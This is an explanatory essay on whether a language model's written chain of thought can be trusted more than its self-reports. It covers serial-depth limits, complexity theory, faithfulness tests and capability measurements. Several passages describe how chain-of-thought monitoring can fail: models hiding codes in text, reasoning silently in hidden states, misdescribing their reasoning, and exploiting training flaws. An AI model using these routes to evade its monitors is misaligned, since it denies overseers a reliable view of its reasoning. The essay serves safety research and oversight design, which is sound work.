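# Why reasoning a model must write down is more trustworthy than its account of silent reasoning

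## Written reasoning, self-reports and the argument for trusting one more than the other

Someone who wants to know how a large language model reached an answer can consult two kinds of text. One is the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. The other is the account a model gives afterwards, when asked how it reached an answer for which it wrote no reasoning. Both are in fluent first-person English, and a reader might not be able to tell them apart from the words alone. But they relate quite differently to the model's computation, and the case for trusting the first kind more than the second rests on that difference.

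### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and people cannot read them directly. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples the next token from these probabilities. The whole process of producing one new token from the input is called a forward pass.

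The software then appends the new token to the input and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the sequence of tokens so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "with this added at the end". Nothing else passes from one run to the next. Real systems do store hidden states from earlier runs, in what engineers call a key-value cache, but only to save time: from the same tokens the model would compute the same values again. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. Whatever that person wants to build on later has to go on the board.

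In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading systems, a layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so a silent line of computation can stretch across many tokens. But each step moves the computation up a layer, and it can't continue past the top one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), points out that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. Each written token is fed back in at the bottom, so the model can continue the computation through all its layers again.

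Written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is text that a model produces before its answer and reads back as input to its later steps. Silent reasoning is computation that stays in the hidden states, within one pass or across several. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits how long silent reasoning can be. Some designs remove this limit through latent recurrence, feeding hidden states back into the network. The best-known is Coconut, proposed by Hao and colleagues in 2024. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut feeds the hidden state at a reasoning position to the model as the next input, as if it were a word's vector, "except no word was ever selected". Another design, which *BDH-CQ* (2026) credits to Geiping and colleagues, runs the same block of layers over the hidden states repeatedly.

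Such designs are attractive because they can carry far more information from one pass to the next than text can. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960 bits. But a developer who replaces the text with hidden states gives up the one place where a person could have read the model's reasoning.

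A self-report, finally, is a model's description, in words, of silent reasoning it has already done.

### One sum, with and without working

A model asked for 17 × 24 + 389 might write "17 × 24 = 408" and then answer 797. When it computes the answer, the line it wrote is part of its input. An experimenter can stop the model after that line, change 408 to 418 and let it continue. If the model takes the product from the line, it will add 389 to 418 and answer 807. Text that later computation uses in this way is load-bearing, meaning that changing or deleting it changes the result.

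Suppose an experimenter asks for the same sum but allows no written working. The model answers 797 and, when asked how it got there, writes, "I multiplied 17 by 24, which gives 408, and added 389." This description may well be true, but the answer didn't depend on its being true, because the model produced the answer first. The answer would still be 797 if the description gave 418 instead of 408, or claimed that the model remembered the result from a textbook.

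A model does not have to use the line it wrote. The question is still in its input, so it may work out the product again, disregard the 418 and answer 797. Zhao, Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on real reasoning. They altered the numbers in steps that came before a passage of self-checking, then asked the model for its answer again. In one case, the model followed its own check to the correct answer. In another, the check was also correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. They call steps decorative when the model does not use them to reach its answer. Finding out whether the model used a given line therefore takes an experiment, because reading the line does not show it.

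The change from 797 to 807 shows that this answer depended on this line on this occasion. It doesn't show that the model needed to write anything, and current models may well get this sum right without written working. Similarly, people who could do the sum in their heads may still copy the product from a sheet of paper, including any misprint in it.

The self-report also enters the model's input once it is written. If the user then asks for twice the product, the model may take 408 (or 418) from its own description. In that case the new answer depends on the description, though the calculation it describes still does not.

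### The argument in premises

The argument for written reasoning that Korbak and colleagues give runs, with its steps laid out, as follows.

1. A model can take only a limited number of serial steps silently.
2. The task needs more serial steps than that.
3. Therefore, if the model completes the task, some intermediate results must have passed through text.
4. Later steps read that text in roughly its ordinary meaning.
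5. Therefore the text carries information about the computation that a person can read.

A serial step is one that has to wait for the result of another, as the addition in the sum above has to wait for the product. A model can do a thousand unrelated multiplications side by side because none of them needs another's result. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) say in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer does a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a little in series, unless it uses written reasoning.

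Premise 1 is a claim about architecture, and it has a formal version in complexity theory. It holds for transformers in which only tokens pass from the top layer back to the bottom, but it would not hold for models with latent recurrence. Outsiders cannot inspect the architecture of the leading commercial models, so support for the premise in those models depends on what companies disclose. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites one such disclosure. After people raised concerns about the architecture of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the company's chief scientist stated that the depth of computation in its frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, the depth of silent computation has grown far less than the models' abilities.

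Whether premise 2 holds depends on the task and the model, and it probably doesn't hold for the sum above. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest harms, those that involve planning ahead and evading detection, probably do require extended reasoning. They leave open whether all of the most serious ones do. The premise also holds for fewer tasks as models become able to do more within their hidden states.

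Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, because a model that finished the task needed the extra steps and could get them only by writing text. But this doesn't establish what the text means. Levy and colleagues make this point by imagining a function that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from combinatorics that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, with each entry calculated from the ones before. A second function could subtract ten from every number it reads, do the same calculation and add ten before it writes. It would work just as well, but the page would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A model with that habit would write "17 × 24 = 418", subtract the ten and answer 797, so it would rely on the written line to reach its answer even though the line would mislead a reader.

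The reply is that a model must acquire such a habit from its training. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing (pretraining), which requires treating words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the resulting tendency to use words in their ordinary meaning a natural-language prior. They add that the argument weakens as training adds other incentives, such as rewards for solving hard problems with whatever text helps. In March 2026 they judged that reasoning training had so far shaped the text less than pretraining had, but that much more reasoning training might change this.

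Sheffield and colleagues list changes that would more directly separate tokens from their ordinary meaning. A developer could add new tokens that never had a human meaning, blend the vectors of several tokens into one input, or train the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for its hidden states. Their criteria deliberately allow ordinary reinforcement learning, so a model can meet them and still write reasoning that nobody can follow. They chose these criteria because they wanted a measure that people could evaluate from the design before training starts.

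The fourth premise is therefore weaker than the first three. Those concern what an architecture can and cannot do, while the fourth is an expectation about what training produces. It has a good explanation behind it but no proof, and Korbak and colleagues qualify it accordingly: "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought." The conclusion is also modest, since it is only that some information about the computation will be readable, without specifying how much.

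The same argument fails at step 3 when applied to a self-report. The silent computation ended before the self-report began, so none of its intermediate results passed through the report, and an error in the report cannot affect it. Training widens the gap between written reasoning and self-reports. Korbak and colleagues observe that when developers reward a model for correct answers, training shapes the reasoning text only through its contribution to the answer. A model that often writes down wrong products and relies on them will lose reward, but one that answers correctly and then misdescribes how it got there will not, unless somebody has found a way to check descriptions and reward the accurate ones.

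A self-report can still be accurate, but it needs a causal link in the other direction, from the hidden state to the words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this requirement grounding, meaning that the description must depend causally on what it describes. He gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training. The statement is true but not grounded, because the model didn't inspect its own architecture to make it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) raises the same doubt about self-descriptions in general, which may be true only because the model learned the correlation separately.

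An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Testing whether a self-report depends on the hidden state it describes requires changing that state and watching the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this by injecting a disturbance at varying positions and checking whether the report follows it. Even when a report passes this test, no mechanism penalizes mistakes in it, and models do misdescribe how they calculate.

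### Load-bearing, complete and faithful

Much of the dispute over written reasoning comes from confusing three properties. Text is load-bearing if later computation uses it. It is complete if it includes everything that mattered to the answer. It is faithful if it accurately describes the model's true reasoning process. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes this definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg.

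*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives formal versions of the first two properties, writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. The text is complete if I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that someone who already has the text would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Everything in the prompt that bore on the answer has then gone through the text. The paper adds a further property, sufficiency, which means that the text is enough to settle the answer, so H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the text, should be low. Jia and colleagues call the load-bearing property "necessity", define it as causal dependence of A on C, and stress that it cannot be established by reading transcripts. Korbak and colleagues use "necessity" for something stronger. As Jia and colleagues say, the properties are logically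 independent, which the sum can be adapted to show.

Take the line "17 × 24 = 408" in a model that uses it. The line carries load, and it is correct as far as it goes, but it is silent on how the model got the product. Perhaps the model added 340 and 68 in its hidden states, or perhaps it had the product by heart. Levy and colleagues make the same point with a function that computes two Catalan numbers at each call and writes down only the second. For this reason they call the written sequence scaffolding and warn against mistaking it for the building. (The formula of Jia and colleagues would not register this kind of gap, as it tracks only what came from the prompt.)

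Suppose a model settles on 797 within its first pass and then writes out faithful and complete working. Changing a digit in that text would not change the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on it. A blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, shows this in a diagram with one arrow from the "actual reasoning" to the text, another from the "actual reasoning" to the answer, and none between the text and the answer. Reasoning text written for an answer the model has already settled on is called post-hoc rationalization, and it need not be dishonest, despite the name. Lanham and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that because such reasoning does not change the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. It is in much the same position as a self-report, although it comes before the answer.

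In the last case, a model writes 418 but uses it to stand for 408. The model's computation depends on the text, but a person who reads the text forms a false belief about that computation. The blog post describes a more sinister variant, in which the text openly argues for an answer on one ground while passing along a hidden argument based on another.

In a common test of whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers slip a hint into the question ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A"). If the model changes its answer to match but its reasoning never mentions the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that the omission shows the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text has to leave things out, and they found that reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still transmit part of the hint's effect to the answer. Their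 objection seems logically right, but someone reading such reasoning still wouldn't learn that the hint had influenced the answer.

That reader is concerned with monitorability, which is how well someone can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. It does not reduce to the other three. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies. In one, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that had changed under an appeal to authority from those that had not, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The other, on security vulnerabilities, found internal representations with a causal influence, but even a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common label.

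### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might let a reader catch misbehaviour. The first is the necessity to think out loud, which means that on some tasks the model cannot succeed unless it writes out its reasoning. The second is propensity, which means that a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measure necessity by making the model answer directly, with no reasoning. They count written reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model then gives that answer with a probability below 0.01.

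Necessity in this sense is a stronger condition than load-bearing, which requires only that the model use the text. Changing the digit in the sum showed that the model had used the line, but to show that it needed the line, one would have to remove it and see the model fail. A model that uses its text out of habit could stop using it without its answers getting worse.

Only a model's need to write its reasoning down could support a guarantee. Suppose a reader finds nothing wrong in a model's written reasoning. If the model could have planned a harmful act silently, the clean text is weak evidence that it is harmless, because a harmful model could have written the same text while keeping its planning in its hidden states. But if the act needed more serial steps than the model can take silently, a model that carried it out must have written down some of its reasoning, where a reader had a chance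 of finding it. A mere propensity to write reasoning down supports no such inference, and it can weaken. Korbak and colleagues mention two possible causes, which are training penalties on the length of the reasoning, which might lead a model to skip steps, and models becoming aware that someone is reading.

Models' propensity to write down their reasoning has still been useful. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training have written phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, though nobody had shown that they needed to write anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. A safety case that assumes this success will continue may therefore depend on models continuing to write down reasoning they don't need to write.

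Necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in writing, and the part a reader cares about may be short enough for the model to do silently. Bürger and colleagues illustrate this with a medical diagnosis. The model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and the patient's age could then influence the diagnosis within a single forward pass. The written reasoning would be necessary for the answer and could be entirely correct without mentioning age.

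## What complexity theory proves about the need to write

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies what resources a problem requires. It makes the limit on silent serial steps precise by treating depth as the relevant resource.

### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns a string of input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Signals flow one way, with no loops. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another's outputs can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with enough parallel hardware.

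A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a general method for solving a problem is a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity classes sort problems by how fast those circuits must grow. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define the two classes that matter most here. In AC0, depth stays constant as the input grows, the number of gates grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n), and an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 adds a majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC0 is strictly larger because AC0 circuits provably cannot compute a majority. P is the class of problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomially many steps. It contains TC0, and researchers believe it contains much more, but nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta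 still described the question as open in August 2026.

A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because it has the same number of layers for a long prompt as for a short one. Researchers prove that it can do no more than such circuits by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joining these together. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is fixed. Each layer also averages over all the earlier tokens, which requires majority gates, so the usual result is that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0.

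That result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows slowly with the input length n, as log n bits. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit, AC0, for fixed precision. On long enough inputs, such a transformer can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

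### What written steps add

How far written reasoning raises this limit depends on how much of it there is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write t(n) for the number of tokens a model may write before it answers, and prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left side means that these problems include every problem a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, can solve in t(n) steps. The right side means that none of them requires more memory than t(n) + log n, because a simulation of the transformer only has to store the tokens written so far and a small workspace, and can recompute the rest from the tokens.

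| Tokens written, for input length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 (AC0 at fixed precision) |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with about log n memory; Li and colleagues tighten this to TC0, or AC0 at fixed precision |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

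Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve while reading its input once.

Li and colleagues explain why log n tokens add so little. If each token can take two values, there are only n possible texts of length log₂ n, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. A wide, shallow computation can therefore do without a short text. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.

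This stops working for longer texts, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. Li and colleagues show that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, however deep the circuit. For each gate, the model looks up the two input values in the text so far, computes the output and writes it as one token. A gate a thousand levels into the circuit is no harder than the first, since its inputs are already in the text. They add that this explains why, in an older experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots did no better than one that answered directly, because dots carry no results back to the bottom layer.

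The positive results rest on idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention (the operation by which a layer draws on earlier tokens) and a slightly altered way of normalizing the vectors, while Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. Both results also show only that some setting of the model's weights could do the computation, and training might never find that setting. The limits, which the argument for written reasoning relies on, don't have this weakness, because training cannot teach a model something that no setting of its weights can do.

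### Composing permutations of five objects

The standard example of a task that seems to need written steps is tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. Each rearrangement is an instruction of five digits, which list the positions to take the objects from. For example, 52341 means "take the fifth object first, then the second, third and fourth, and finally the first." In a short version of the task, the objects start in the order 12345, and the solver applies four instructions, writing down the new order (the running product) after each.

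| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 23145 | 23145 |
| 12453 | 23451 |
| 52341 | 13452 |
| 15234 | 12345 |

In the third row, for instance, the order was 23451, so the fifth object (1) moves to the front and the first object (2) moves to the end. The last instruction happens to restore the original order. The formal problem is to decide whether a given list of n permutations restores the original order.

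A simple tally can't answer it, because the order of the instructions matters. Applying the first two in reverse order gives 24153 instead of 23451. But a model that writes down the running product at each step needs only the latest product and the next instruction, and both are in its input.

Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth is proportional to log n. Li and colleagues use this theorem to show that if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer at log n precision can solve the problem at every length without writing, while one that writes about n tokens can. Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but no one has proved it. At fixed precision the result needs no conjecture, because the problem provably lies outside AC0.

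Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, the models' accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing one of five numbers would achieve. When the models wrote out the running products, they solved the task. The running products also give a model more to learn from, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained another group of models to predict the same running products without feeding them back as input. This group did not solve the task well either, which shows that the improvement came from reading the products back.

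Going down the list takes one step per permutation, but permutations can also be combined in pairs. The first two instructions above amount to 23451 and the last two to 51234, and a parallel machine could work out both at once and then combine them. Four permutations take two rounds this way, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The conjecture is that no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length. But a list of any realistic length needs only a few rounds, and a model with dozens of layers might have room for them. The theorem therefore does not show that such a model has to write anything to get through a list of a thousand permutations, although a trained model may well not have learned the parallel method.

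### Putting a number on silent depth

Theorems about ever-longer inputs don't say how much a particular model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a figure for each model, and counting layers would not give them one, since it is unclear what counts as a layer or whether one kind of layer is deeper than another. They count elementary operations instead. In their circuits the wires carry numbers rather than bits. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it may apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. The depth of a network f is then

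Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f with a number of gates polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without that cap on size, the minimum could be a giant lookup table, which is shallow but far too large to build.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens a model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of readable points and the next. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass. It is nearly the same whether the model writes ten tokens or ten thousand, changing only slightly because the input gets longer.

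They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products in two rounds of pairs (2) and again replaces negatives with zero (1), for a depth of 4.
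- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four multiplications in a layer count as one step because they happen in parallel, and summing k numbers takes log₂ k steps, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs.

The same procedure gives 11,322 + 20·log₂ T for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length therefore adds only 20. Of the model's 62 layers, 52 use only a window of recent tokens and add 185 each. The other ten use the whole text and add 165 + 2·log₂ T each. Converting tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to a prediction at the end adds another 52. At the full length of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, so the total is 11,662.

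These figures are upper bounds. Any circuit that computes the network gives an upper bound on its depth, but finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable. The figures also depend on the choice of gates. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 and Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954. The second figure is lower mainly because Sheffield and colleagues allow gates that compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several operations. Depth figures are therefore most useful as a ratio between two models measured in the same way.

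### How depth grows in different designs

The ratios between designs are much larger than any difference in counting. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in a hidden state and T the number of tokens.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) × number of silent steps |
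| Full-bandwidth transformer | One forward pass × number of tokens written |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | About one forward pass |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | One forward pass × number of denoising steps |

In a recurrent network, each layer passes a hidden state from one token to the next. A silent computation can therefore move up a layer or along a token, and its length grows linearly with T instead of with log T. In a continuous latent chain of thought such as Coconut, the silent computation goes through the whole stack of layers again at every step, so a thousand steps give a thousand times the depth of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a model that stores hidden states in a memory that lasts from one query to the next. They cannot bound its depth in terms of L, T and D, because any item in the memory could be the product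 of arbitrarily long silent computation.

The full-bandwidth transformer is harder to classify because it writes ordinary text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) merge the top layer's hidden state with the vector of the token just written and feed the result in at the bottom. They point out that this does not change how the total serial depth of writing grows, because writing T tokens still takes T passes through L layers. But in a standard transformer, every handover from the top layer to the bottom goes through a token that people can read. Here a hidden state travels alongside the token, so a chain of computation can run through all T passes without depending on the words, instead of through only one.

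Developers also have good commercial reasons to build such a model. The change adds less than 1% to the computation per token. In Wang and colleagues' tests of billion-parameter models, the changed models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about one and a half times as much text. They often wrote shorter reasoning too, as one would expect if some of the work had moved into the hidden states.

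The bound on depth for DiffusionGemma, a Google model, depends heavily on what counts as readable. The model starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, a process called denoising. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on, whose depth is at most 21,235. If the states between revisions are readable, DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times the bound for Gemma. If they are not, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma's. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so the typical depth would be about a third of that figure.

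Engels and colleagues tested whether the states are readable by stripping each vector down to its most probable candidate tokens. Keeping only the top eight, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not reduce the model's performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. With the 3% cutoff, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text, or close to it. This is decent evidence for the lower figure. But the researchers attribute the result partly to a design choice that keeps the vectors close to those of real tokens, and they warn that heavy training on outcomes could make a future model's states harder to read.

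### A measure that can be settled before training

A test like that needs a finished model, which the developer has already paid for. In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a stricter version of opaque serial depth that doesn't require a finished model. They call it NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. It is the length of the longest path that passes through no natural-language-rooted node, and most of their work goes into defining these nodes.

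Pretraining must have taught the model to produce material at this point that people understand, whether prose, code or images. Almost every token the model can emit there must also have got its meaning from pretraining, except for a few markers with a set function, such as the one that ends a text. The text must not have been trained as a code for hidden states. Finally, training must not adjust the model by tracing errors backwards through the point as if it were a continuous quantity, because that would tune the output for its usefulness to the next layer instead of for its meaning.

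A company can check all of this from the architecture, the training plan and the way it intends to run the model. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues offer the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with d for the size of the hidden state, S for the length of the text and both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 they found by going through the model in detail.

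By this measure, the depth of ordinary models has grown slowly, and no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. If past trends in computing power continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year. Switching to latent recurrence could suddenly multiply it many times over.

A model can meet these criteria and still write gibberish, so Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible reasoning as well. They decided against it, partly because developers might then train the text to look clean, which could make it less faithful. Their rules for NLS depth treat blends of tokens as opaque, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as readable. Under NLS depth, DiffusionGemma is a high-depth model regardless of what Engels and colleagues were able to decode.

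A high depth figure doesn't always mean a greater capacity for silent reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores unusually high because each layer runs a long, repetitive routine twice to rescale 16 numbers. Across 61 layers, these routines add 12,200 to its depth. They have no learned parameters and can't contribute to reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute the score to a flaw in their definition.

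### From a limit on depth to a need to write

To conclude that a model has to write, we need to know the depth the task requires and the depth the model has available silently. Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the silent depth, so it is never lower than the depth the model can actually use. A task that required a depth of 12,000 would exceed this bound for Gemma 3 27B, so the model could not do it without writing.

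Nobody knows how much depth the tasks that worry people require. Proving that a problem requires a certain depth means ruling out every shallower circuit of reasonable size, and complexity theorists have not managed this even for the broad question of whether TC0 equals P. The closest relevant result concerns planning under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis which implies, under widely believed conjectures, that circuits of depth log n cannot solve a standard version of this problem. This suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the result only describes how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so it does not tell us whether a particular plan to sabotage a project needs a depth of 500 or 50,000. Sheffield and colleagues argue that setting up a rogue copy of a model, for example, would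 take repeated rounds of developing and revising a strategy, which is a plausible judgment about the task but has not been proved.

The theorems also apply only to methods that get every input right. A model that is right 90% of the time, or that has learned a shortcut for the common cases, may need much less depth, and that level of accuracy would be enough for many harmful purposes. So researchers also directly measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

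Even when a task forces a model to write, the theorems don't determine which steps it writes down. Suppose a model can combine ten permutations silently and has a list of a thousand. It could write only the running product after every tenth permutation, a hundred entries in all. A reader who wanted the product after the 437th would find only those after the 430th and 440th. The reader could work out the missing product from the permutations in the prompt, but would have no way to reconstruct a skipped step that depended on the model's own judgment.

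### What the tokens mean

In these proofs, the model needs the text it writes to compute its answer, but the text doesn't resemble an explanation and would be of little use to a reader. In Li and colleagues' construction, the model writes a string of gate values, and someone without the circuit diagram would see only zeros and ones. In Merrill and Sabharwal's, each token records a change to the state and tape of a Turing machine.

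The same holds for the permutations. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a model with 120 spare tokens could write each running product as a single token. The proof would still hold if the token for the order 13452 were "13452", "Tuesday" or a comma, as long as the model wrote and read it consistently.

The natural-language prior makes such a habit unlikely. A model that treated "Tuesday" as a permutation would predict badly in pretraining whenever the word appeared in an ordinary sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count training to satisfy human judges as a source of the prior, and they rank several kinds of intermediate state by how strongly the prior should apply. From strongest to weakest, these are the reasoning of models that have had only pretraining and instruction tuning, the intermediate text of diffusion models, the reasoning of models trained with rewards for correct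 answers, blends of tokens, continuous latent thoughts, and ordinary hidden states.

They do not claim that the prior guarantees anything. Human writing depends on the physical world as well as on what its authors understood, so a model might learn to put into words things that no person has grasped, though they think this matters little in practice. A more practical concern is that readable values may not reveal the reasoning behind them. If one revision of a diffusion model's text contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader learns that the model changed its guess but not why.

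The text could also be under pressure because a token holds much less information than a hidden state. In Gemma 3 1B, a token can carry at most 18 bits, because the vocabulary has 262,144 (2¹⁸) entries, while a hidden state of 1,152 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 18,432 bits. A thousand tokens can therefore carry at most 18,000 bits, slightly less than one hidden state, although the model may use only a fraction of either capacity.

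This partly helps a reader, because the text has little room for anything beyond the plain meaning of the words. But strong pressure to solve hard problems could also push a model to use that room more efficiently than English does. Sheffield and colleagues mention this as an argument that a tighter bottleneck might encourage hidden codes, though they are unsure how much weight it deserves. They also suggest that a model that can reason at length in its hidden states might work out how to conceal information in text, and that a shallower model trained on its output could then learn to do the same, even if it could not have invented the method itself.

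One way to look for such codes is to paraphrase the reasoning, keeping its ordinary meaning, and see whether the model still does as well. If the model relied only on that meaning, it should. If it relied on something else, such as a pattern in the choice of synonyms, the paraphrase would probably destroy that signal and performance would fall. A known weakness of the test is that performance may also fall simply because the new wording is unfamiliar to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment that dealt with this by first training the model a little on both the original and the paraphrased text. They also note a more basic limit: a transformer can support hidden codes that no monitor could detect, as cryptographers have shown. They expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to use such a code would eventually succeed.

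## Experiments that remove or alter the written reasoning

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to make it answer without any. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) did this with three small open-weight models, using 800 questions from each of four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In one condition the models could write only 32 or 64 tokens, enough for an answer but not for much working. In the other they could write up to 2,048. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored as follows:

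| Benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Across the three models, writing out the reasoning raised scores on the two mathematics sets by 54 to 68 percentage points and on MMLU and ARC by at most 4.6. Accuracy without written reasoning also fell as problems needed more serial steps, while accuracy with it hardly changed. We would expect this if models can do only a limited number of serial steps without writing them down. But the models may have seen the MMLU and ARC questions in training, so their high scores there without written reasoning might come from memory. The theorem that inspired the study can't explain the failures, since for these models it guarantees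 failure only on prompts of more than 10^(10³⁴) tokens.

### How much a model can do without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), measured what models can do without written reasoning by how long the same tasks take people. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, software tool use, and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

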